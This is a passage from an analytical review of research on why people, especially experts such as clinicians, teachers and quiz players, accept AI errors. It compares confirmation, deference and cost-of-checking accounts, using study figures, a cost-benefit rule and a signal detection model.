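Wies and colleagues' counts allow a check against real clinicians. The clinicians were right in 66% of their first diagnoses and the AI in 80%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 100 of the 1,508 cases, but both were wrong in 150. When they agreed, they were right 85% of the time, rather than the 89% expected if their errors were unrelated. Wies and colleagues describe the two sets of judgments as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis before seeing any advice. That kept the AI from influencing the clinicians,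 but both could still get the same difficult pictures wrong.

Even so, agreement was useful to these clinicians. It raised the chance that a diagnosis was right from 66% to 85%, so a busy clinician makes good use of her spare minutes by checking the disagreements instead. Rosenbacke's physicians had much less reason to be reassured by agreement. They were initially right only half the time, the AI was right 60% of the time, and when the two agreed they were right in 35 of 59 cases (59%). Treating those cases as settled was a mistake, whatever the psychological explanation.

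The same data give stronger support to the other half of the confirmation account, that experts discount advice that contradicts them. The AI was right in 359 of the 505 cases (71%) where it contradicted the melanoma clinicians. The clinicians switched to its answer in 263 of those cases and ended up right in 281. Rosenbacke's physicians were right in 23 of their 51 conflicts with the AI after seeing its predictions, and in 28 after also seeing its explanations, but they would have been right in 31 if they had always followed it. Both groups would therefore have made fewer errors in these conflicts by always following the AI, though their resistance was not necessarily irrational, since clinicians cannot be expected to know the AI's record on cases they have not seen resolved.

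Rosenbacke describes a dispute among medical ethicists over using AI as a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel proposed that a physician should consult another human only when the AI disagrees with her. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs checking too, since both parties can be wrong. If the errors were unrelated, Kempt and Nagel's rule would send 320 of the 1,000 questions above to another person and let 40 errors through. If half of the errors were shared, it would send only 200 and let 100 through. The rule works worst for an AI system that has learned to copy its users' mistakes, which would also seem the most agreeable.

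*AI and XAI second opinion* (XAI is short for explainable AI), which Rosenbacke wrote with three colleagues as a contribution to that dispute, recommends that physicians decide before they consult the AI and that the system remind them of false confirmation. Deciding first clearly helps, because the AI's answer can then contradict the physician's own judgment. But it is unlikely to solve the problem of false confirmation. The 11 Swedish physicians had all decided first, and even after the explanations they kept 23 of the 24 errors that the AI shared.

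### Quiz teams with two AI partners

A quiz tournament provides a harder test, because the players played both with and against AI. In Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and competed with the help of 16 AI systems. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI partners' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones.

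In 998 cases, the team was wrong at first and at least one AI partner offered the right answer. The teams failed to adopt it in only 3.9% of those cases. But in 31 of the 998, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. The teams missed the right answer in 20 of these (64.5%).

The gap between 3.9% and 64.5% overstates the effect of having an ally. In 820 of the 998 cases the team was unsure of its answer, and unsure teams give up their answers easily. Among confident teams, those with an AI on their side missed the right answer in 17 of 21 cases (81%), compared with 8.3% of 157 cases for those without one. That difference is still very large, although it rests on only 21 cases with an AI ally.

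Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their counts suggest that when one AI agreed with the team and the other disagreed, the two-to-one majority was usually right. In 604 cases, the team's first answer was right and at least one AI supported it. Both AIs can have supported it in at most 421 of these, so the AIs were split in at least 183. The lone AI was right against the team and the other AI in 31 cases. When the AIs were split and one side was right, the majority was therefore right about six times in seven.

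The 31 cases look bad because they include only those where the majority was wrong, and even a team that behaved sensibly would have got most of them wrong. The players did better than if they had always sided with the majority, since they abandoned the majority's answer in 11 of the 31 cases where it was wrong and in only about three of the 604 where it was right.

It is unclear whether more skilled teams used AI better, because Gor and colleagues give three different answers. Their plot of the teams shows no relation between skill at quizzes and skill at using AI. Middling teams had the best balance, while one strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. But in their introduction they describe highly skilled teams as especially prone to having a wrong answer confirmed, and in an appendix they report that high-skill players judged the AI better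 than low-skill ones. Data from nine teams can hardly settle the question, and they give no good reason to think that people who know more answers are also better at judging when to believe an AI.

### Crediting the machine with competence

Automation researchers have studied deference for longer than confirmation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automated cockpits, introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s and described it as a mental shortcut. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students performed a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, which students without it usually caught. They also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted,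 although they had learned that the gauges were always right.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built this into a general account that connected automation bias with complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seems to be working well. In both cases, they argued, a person gives less attention to the raw information because an apparently reliable system is already handling it. The person may not look at the evidence, or may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier research that this happens to experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

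On this account, expertise does not protect people from AI errors once they stop checking. An AI system that is nearly always right is also more dangerous in one respect, because each correct answer gives users another reason to stop checking before a rare wrong one appears.

People can also defer to a machine while paying attention. The nurse in the dispensing cabinet case was attentive but trusted the machine too much, so a redesigned display, which might help someone who has stopped looking, would not have helped.

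If deference matters more than ignorance, good clinicians should give up right answers about as readily as others do, and in the melanoma study they did. Wies and colleagues looked separately at the 15 clinicians whose first diagnoses were more accurate than the AI's. When these clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong diagnosis in 12 of 26 cases (46%), compared with 64 of 146 (44%) for all 109 clinicians and 6 of 24 (25%) for the 20 weakest. This goes against the radiology experiments, in which the most experienced readers resisted bad advice best. However, the groups here are small, and Wies and colleagues sorted clinicians by their score on about 14 images each, not by experience.

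The best clinicians also made more mistakes with the AI (38 in 205 diagnoses) than without it (26). Rosenbacke and two colleagues had pointed to this loss in the comment that Wies and colleagues were answering. Part of the loss probably has nothing to do with the AI, because anyone chosen for an unusually good first score is likely to do a little worse the second time. In eight of the 20 diagnoses that these clinicians changed from right to wrong, the AI had agreed with their right answer, so wrong advice cannot have caused those eight errors.

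Clinicians in that study also rated their trust in the AI's advice on each case from 1 to 10, and Rosenbacke compared the lowest and highest ratings. The table shows how often clinicians changed their first diagnosis.

| First diagnosis and AI advice | Trust above 8 | Trust below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 85.7% | 15.8% |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 90.9% | 5.7% |
| Both wrong | 2.3% | 50.0% |

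Clinicians who trusted the advice followed it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The bottom row links deference with confirmation, because clinicians who trusted the AI almost never questioned an error they shared with it, while those who distrusted it reconsidered half of such errors. But clinicians rated their trust on the same cases they were deciding, and a clinician who has just taken advice will naturally call it trustworthy. The high-trust cases were also easier, with 79% of first diagnoses correct compared with 53% in the low-trust cases. The figures therefore show that trusting the advice and following it are correlated, but not which causes the other.

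What people say about their trust in an AI may not match how they use it. One physician in Rosenbacke's study insisted on understanding an algorithm before using it, but changed four judgments after seeing only the prediction and none after seeing the explanation. Another said that explanations improved trust, but never followed the AI.

Wrong advice can also leave people more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing made-up AI findings. When the findings were wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. In one set of cases where the findings were right, confidence rose by only 1.5 points. A doctor who checks only when she feels unsure would have had no warning. General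 practitioners are not skin specialists, though, and it may be reasonable for them to think that a dedicated system is better at assessing lesions than they are.

Seeing the AI fail may not be enough to correct such a belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute concluded from two experiments with practising physicians that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. If so, experts will not necessarily become more careful as they see more of a system's mistakes.

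### One wrong mark under two labels

Most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of the advice's content from the effect of its source. A physician who follows a wrong prediction may be deferring to AI in particular, or simply unsure and ready to follow anyone. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these effects by giving teachers the same wrong mark and changing only its supposed source. They also made the task so easy that lack of knowledge could not explain the result.

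The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, with about 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient. Half of the teachers in each group were told that the suggested mark came from a human colleague, and half that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

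Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 in place would score 3, and one who corrected it fully would score 0.

| Suggested mark of 5/10 | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
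| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made teachers' marks less fair. The raw difference is 14% of the distance under the human label, and it rises to 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. An increase of 0.30 is equivalent to one extra teacher in ten leaving the mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8. The effect is modest, but it could matter a great deal for a student near a pass mark.

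When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. This result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, because the confidence interval includes effects of that size. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one, so nearly half of the original three-point error remained, even though the information needed to correct it was on the screen. Most of the deference in this experiment was therefore to a mark that somebody had already given, and the AI label added a little more. The experiment can't show how far the suggested mark itself pulled teachers from the fair one, because no group marked the same work without a suggestion.

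The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities subjects, or felt confident with technology. In each of these groups it widened the distance for harsh marks by 0.44 to 0.53 points. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference by years of teaching experience. This evidence gives schools no reason to expect that their best-qualified and most technically confident staff would be better at checking AI marks.

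Goulas and colleagues suggest that the effect occurred for harsh marks in particular because severity makes a grader look competent, an idea with some support in older psychological research on critics. After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, sense of responsibility and other qualities. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, attributed 73% of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the analysis took each factor separately and the ratings overlap.

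This explanation has a serious problem. Goulas and colleagues describe the AI label as raising the grader's perceived ability, but teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the human colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after their marks, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. On a scale from −5 to +5, teachers were on average neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03) and somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). It is therefore difficult to explain their apparent deference by conscious belief in the AI's superiority.

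Under the attention account, teachers may instead have looked less carefully at the list because they saw a finished mark, and then adjusted that mark a little. Counting the correct parts would have taken a few seconds, but the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, with nothing for being right. We can't tell from the final marks whether a teacher who gave a 6 skipped the count to save a little effort, or counted four correct parts out of five, knew the fair mark, and deferred anyway.

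## The case that the cost of checking decides

On the third account, people let AI errors through because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. The Greek teachers who left a wrong mark almost unchanged, for example, may have had too little to gain from checking it. Ignorance and deference still matter, but mainly because they affect what people expect a check to achieve.

### When a check pays

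Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI's output is wrong, and d the chance that checking will find the error if there is one. L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check. A check prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability p × d. The expected saving is therefore p × d × L, and it makes sense to check when

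p × d × L > c

Suppose a person thinks 5% of outputs are wrong, a check would find 80% of errors, and an error that gets through would take 100 minutes to fix. A check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes. The table applies the rule to a check that takes 3 minutes, using only illustrative numbers.

| Person | p | d | Most a check is worth | Cost of the check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
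| Expert, no deadline | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Novice, no deadline | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| Expert who thinks the AI is rarely wrong | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.6 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| Expert whose deadline doubles the price of a minute | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | No |

Inexperience lowers d, trust in the AI lowers p, and a deadline raises c, so a single inequality covers all three conditions. A novice who skips the check is being reasonable rather than lazy, because he would miss most errors even if he looked. He would probably also take longer than an expert, which would raise c. The deadline matters only because it makes time more valuable now than later. If the expert expected to be just as busy when the error came to light, L would rise in proportion to c and the check would still be worthwhile.

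The rule also helps explain why the physicians moved on once the AI agreed with them. In the earlier example of two judges with unrelated errors, about 6% of the answers they agreed on were wrong. With the same d and L as before, it is worth spending up to 4.7 minutes to check one of those answers. When the judges disagree, the AI is wrong half the time, and it is worth spending up to 40 minutes.

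*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. For instance, a person who is right 90% of the time gains five percentage points of accuracy by working out her own answer instead of accepting one from an AI that is right 85% of the time. If a right answer is worth an hour of her time, that gain is worth 3 minutes. If she needs 5 minutes to work out an answer, she does better to accept the AI's. Deference can't explain that choice, because she knows she is more accurate than the AI.

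### A better AI and the same number of errors

People have less reason to check an AI system as it improves. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 100 tasks, and its user checks every task and catches 80% of the errors, so two get through. If the AI then improves to 2 errors in 100 tasks and the user stops checking, two errors still get through.

If the user loses 100 minutes to each missed error and spends 3 on each check, they were right to stop checking once the AI improved. Before the improvement, they spent 300 minutes on checks and lost 200 to two missed errors, for a total of 500. Now they lose only the 200. Continuing to check would have taken 340 minutes, with 300 for the checks and an average of 40 for missed errors. The better AI has therefore saved the user 300 minutes, but as many errors get through as before.

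Users can decide how much to check by weighing their own losses if they bear the loss from a missed error. But a clinician who misses a wrong dose loses less than the patient does, and a reviewer whose employer counts finished files may lose nothing. People who weigh only their own losses will stop checking too early, even if they calculate well.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) develops this into a formal model in which people also decide how long to check. In the model, people let through just as many errors after the AI improves, provided they judge the error rate correctly and still find some checking worthwhile. For example, suppose every 3 minutes of checking halves the number of errors left, and a person stops when so few remain that another minute isn't worth it. If the AI's error rate halves, the person reaches that point 3 minutes sooner, with the same number of errors left. But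 making outputs easier to verify should reduce both the errors and the total time. The paper's tests use AI reviewers, so they cannot confirm that people behave this way.

Rarer errors may also be harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so d can fall along with p. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example above, one of the two remaining errors would get through even if the user checked everything.

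Long chains of automated steps need more frequent checks because errors compound. If each step is 70% reliable, five in a row would all succeed only about 17% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that schedules checks on AI agents by weighing the risk of error against the cost of stopping to confirm. When each step is no more than 70% reliable, the model puts a check after nearly every step.

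### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, April 2023) is the best-known test of the claim that the cost of checking decides which AI errors people let through. In its five experiments, 731 online workers had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). The easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50.

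Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, either as a path drawn on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of maze, with a suggestion only | 340 | More over-reliance on medium mazes than on easy ones |
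| A drawn path or no explanation | The same 340 | Less over-reliance with the path on hard mazes; no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
| Written directions or a drawn path | 340 (170 new) | More over-reliance with written directions, on medium and hard mazes |
| How clearly the path showed the AI's mistake, on hard mazes | 286 (31 new) | No over-reliance with the clearest path |
| A bonus of $0.50 or $0.01 for each hard maze solved | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
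| A choice between higher pay and having the AI's explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read |

The rule predicts most of these results. A drawn path saves little checking in an easy maze, which people can solve at a glance, but a lot in a hard one. Written directions save hardly any, because the reader has to trace every turn. People who had them accepted as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation.

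Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier research. In one such experiment, reading the AI's explanation of a text took about as much work as reading the text itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn path to reduce over-reliance on medium mazes too, but the experiment didn't confirm this. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because the estimate leaned in the expected direction and its margin of error ran from a slight increase in over-reliance to a sizeable decrease. The figure of zero over-reliance is just as uncertain, since it comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong suggestions, with the path turning blue where it crossed a wall. The researchers also compared these 15, and the 170 people who read written directions, with participants from an earlier round, instead of assigning everyone to a group at the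 same time.

A larger problem is that they recorded which exit people chose but not whether people had checked it. Someone who accepts a wrong exit from a huge maze may have decided that checking was not worth the effort, or may have searched for several minutes and got lost. In the rule's terms, a harder maze both raises c and lowers d. Someone who gives up and guesses also has a one in four chance of picking the AI's wrong exit. A blue line through a wall shows people the error whether or not they meant to look for it.

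The bonus experiment is more convincing because it changed only the bonus for a right answer. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, so the 50-cent bonus equaled two and a half minutes' pay and the one-cent bonus equaled 3 seconds' pay. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check certain to find any error would be worth up to 30 seconds of a participant's time at the higher bonus and about half a second at the lower one.

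Money cannot have been the only thing people weighed, however. The first experiment paid no bonus, yet participants still used the drawn path to catch errors in hard mazes, and some said they enjoyed the puzzles. L therefore has to include the satisfaction people get from being right, which is hard to measure and may be lower in repetitive work, such as checking 200 insurance claims in a day.

The AI was simulated, so later advances in AI do not make these results out of date, but later research has qualified them. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. According to that paper's subtitle, explanations that listed the features behind an AI's decision reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which is almost the reverse of the earlier pattern.

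The two results can both be right. A hard maze takes much less work to check when the path is drawn on it. With a list of features, readers still have to do the checking themselves, and they can use the list only if the decision is easy enough to judge without it. So difficulty alone doesn't determine whether an explanation will help. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) likewise accepts a cost-benefit account of why explanations sometimes fail, but warns against generalising it to all work with AI.

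### Explanations that can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. It does not have to describe how the AI reached its conclusion. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the quotation alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

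One review of 29 tasks from earlier studies compared how well a person and an AI did together with how well each did alone. Together they did better than either alone in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score but without an explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing.

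The split is unusually clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the studies had reported their results. Five successes are also few. But the count is not the only support for the argument, which also accounts for why the usual explanations help so little. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and the reader sees nothing wrong. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices will either reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

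Even a poor AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling system that is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept its right answers, reject all its wrong ones and label those images herself, which would raise her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Most professional judgments are harder to check. Fok and Weld doubt that any explanation can let a judge verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Checking also requires knowledge of the task. Even to check a path through a maze, people have to know that it cannot cross a wall. A lack of knowledge therefore limits how much easier a better interface can make checking.

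In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand. Citing sources is one of the more promising kinds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on invented AI answers, finds that effects are more reliable when a feature of the response, such as its sources, makes the answer easier to verify. An explanation, by contrast, may only make an answer feel complete.

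Fok and Weld also question whether following wrong advice is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person is right to follow the AI, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge people by whether their policy was sensible given what they could have known. By that standard, some of the over-reliance in experiments is good judgment that happened to lead to a wrong answer.

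### Verification complexity in prescribing

Healthcare researchers use the term "verification complexity" for how hard it is to check whether an automated system is right. If a gauge has a marked danger zone, a person can see at a glance whether the needle is in it. If the display shows only numbers, the person has to remember the safe range for each one.

In their 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera rated the tasks in 40 papers by this measure and linked automation bias to diagnoses that are hard to verify. They suggested reducing the mental load on users. But only six of the papers came from healthcare, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

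Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) then tested the idea directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 Australian medical students a series of fictional patients and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software sometimes warned about it, sometimes had no alerts, and sometimes warned about a safe medicine instead. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and they knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong.

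Students missed 8% of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were correct, 49% when there were no alerts and 78% when the alerts were wrong. Simple cases had three medicines, while complex ones had eight and more patient details to compare them against. With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complex ones. If the cost of checking decided what gets through, wrong alerts should have led to more misses in the complex cases. Interrupting the students made no difference either.

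This result is only weak evidence against the idea that the cost of checking decides which errors people let through. Even without alerts, students missed nearly as many errors in simple cases (46%) as in complex ones (48%), so the extra material seems to have made the task little harder. Having more medicines in a case also did not make each one harder to look up.

A later analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), used the software's record of when students opened the drug reference to compare those who looked up the dangerous medicine with those who did not. It excluded the interrupted cases.

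| Alerts | Looked up the dangerous medicine | Missed the error after looking | Missed it without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 35% | 58% |
| Wrong | 15% | 46% | 83% |

When the software was checking for errors and gave no warning about the dangerous medicine, students looked it up only a third as often. The reference was just as easy to open, so c had not changed. p probably had, because students took the missing warning as a sign that the medicine was safe. The finding therefore supports the rule as a whole more than it supports the claim that cost matters most.

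The table also gives a rough idea of d. Students who opened the right page still missed the error in 35% to 46% of cases, although the page contained what they needed. Their checks therefore caught a smaller share of errors than the 80% in the earlier example. However, the students chose when to look, and the more careful ones may have looked more often, so the gap between those who looked and those who did not may overstate the effect of looking.

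There are two signs that students were economising on effort. First, when they used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, which works out to roughly a minute on the reference whether they had three medicines to verify or eight. Second, in a separate analysis of mental load that Lyell and colleagues also describe, students who missed dangerous medicines reported a lower load than those who caught them. If too much load had caused the errors, the students who missed them should have reported a higher load.

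### When people misjudge the odds

The main objection to the cost account is that people do not know p, d or c, and may be badly wrong about all of them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking is costly, as the rule predicts. It also cites evidence that they overestimate what language models know. A person who thinks an AI is wrong 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, will check far too little even if they apply the rule perfectly.

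People also overestimate how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,691 participants did short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. Participants expected AI help to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. Experience did not correct the mistake. Participants who had to use AI for the first two tasks became more convinced that it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it.

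These experiments measured the time and effort of using AI, not of checking it. They are still relevant because redoing a task by hand is one way to check an answer, and participants overestimated the effort that would take, though they were close to right about the time.

It is also better to be somewhat too suspicious of an AI system than somewhat too trusting, because underestimating its error rate causes a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor. *Counting the Bandages* models the loss from misjudging the error rate as proportional to m − 1 − ln m, where m is the true rate divided by the rate the person believes. Someone who believes the rate is half its true value (m = 2) loses 0.31 units, while someone who believes it is double (m = 0.5) loses 0.19.

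The usual reply to the objection is that the rule uses the values of p, d and c that people believe, so it can describe their behaviour even when those beliefs are wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that much of the weighing is unconscious. The rule would still predict that people check more when errors do more damage or checking takes less effort.

That reply saves the account but makes it less informative. If an employee lets errors through because she wrongly believes the AI is almost perfect, the inequality correctly describes her decision, but her false belief causes it, and making checks a little easier may not help. And if researchers can decide what she believed after seeing what she did, they can make the rule fit any behavior. A convincing test has to measure beliefs, or change one quantity while holding the others constant.

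Beliefs may also spread from person to person. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of users who influence one another. When a poor AI worked on hard tasks, the cost of checking was one of the two strongest influences on over-reliance. Lowering that cost did not reduce the harm from bad decisions, but making other people's checking highly visible led almost everyone to check. Because the simulated users follow the modellers' assumptions, the result only gives reason to doubt that lowering the cost is always enough.

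Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This request was reasonable under the rule, because good evidence about p, gathered once, can show which kinds of case are worth checking.

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when only the stakes of an error or the effort of a check changes. Rewarding accuracy raises L, and providing a search tool lowers c, but neither tells people how good the AI is. If people then reject more wrong advice and keep accepting right advice, they could already tell the difference but had lacked a reason to try. If nothing changes, ignorance or deference is the better explanation. Countdown experiments are harder to interpret because a short time limit makes each minute more valuable and can also cut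 a check off before it finds anything, which lowers d.

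## Do experts recognise wrong advice, or only take less advice?

The three accounts also differ on how expertise protects people. If people let errors through because they lack knowledge, experts should reject more wrong advice and still accept right advice, because they can tell the two apart. If people accept advice based on their beliefs, experts may reject more advice of both kinds because they are confident in their own judgment. If people skip checks because checking takes time and effort, expertise should also help them tell right advice from wrong, because an expert's check is more likely to find an error, but only among experts who check. Researchers can separate these possibilities only if they look at what people do with right advice as well as wrong advice.

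### Two ways to reject more wrong advice

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose a person accepts a suggestion if its plausibility to them is above some threshold. Suppose also that, for a novice, wrong suggestions have an average plausibility of 0 and right ones an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the novice accepts 50% of the wrong suggestions and 84% of the right ones.

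An expert could reject more wrong suggestions because she accepts less advice overall, or because she is better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. For example, if she scores suggestions by how right they seem, the scores might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for wrong suggestions and 1 for right ones. Raising her threshold for acceptance to 1 would then make her accept 16% of the wrong suggestions and only 50% of the right ones. If she knew enough to give right suggestions an average score of 2, the same threshold would make her accept 84% of them and the same 16% of the wrong ones.

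Two numbers describe the difference:

d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is −1. The first number, d′, measures discrimination and is unrelated to the d in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. The second, c, measures reluctance to accept advice, and is positive for people who tend to reject it and negative for people who tend to accept it. The table assumes 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 80 right.

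| Person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 77 |
| Reluctant expert | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 57 |
| Discriminating expert | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84 |

A researcher who studies only wrong advice cannot tell the two experts apart. But the reluctant expert rejects 40 right suggestions along with about 17 wrong ones, and ends up with 20 fewer correct answers than the novice. With a d′ of 1 and an AI this reliable, she would get the most correct answers (81) by accepting 97% of the right advice and 81% of the wrong. Reluctance makes more sense when the AI is less accurate or the person is more accurate. According to *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

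Some of the earlier radiology results suggest that experts recognise wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, for example, experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong. However, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises other research which suggests that experts may only take less advice. Wrong advice misled novices more, but experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore right advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

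### Trained tutors and online participants

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise is specific and credits the student's effort rather than talent. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with suggestions from GPT-4, an early large language model from OpenAI. The suggestions gave the AI's verdict, in some conditions with highlighted words, written reasons or both. In each AI condition, 4 of the 20 suggestions were wrong.

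Chen and colleagues report overall over-reliance of 66.0% among tutors and 74.4% among the others. These figures are hard to interpret because they average all five conditions, including the one without AI. Even without AI, tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time on the examples that the AI misjudged, and the others 53.6% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline when participants saw only the AI's verdict.

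| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples the AI got wrong** | | |
| Wrong answers without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers with AI | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Change | +14.4 points | +21.9 points |
| **Examples the AI got right** | | |
| Wrong answers without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers with AI | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Change | −4.5 points | −8.9 points |

The tutors were harmed less by wrong advice than the online participants were, but also helped less by right advice. Out of every 100 examples, the tutors got about two more right than the online participants among those where the AI was wrong, and about six fewer among those where it was right. They scored lower overall because they overrode more correct advice. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the tutors' score only from 69.6% to 70.3%, while the online participants' score rose from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups would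 have scored 80% by accepting every suggestion.

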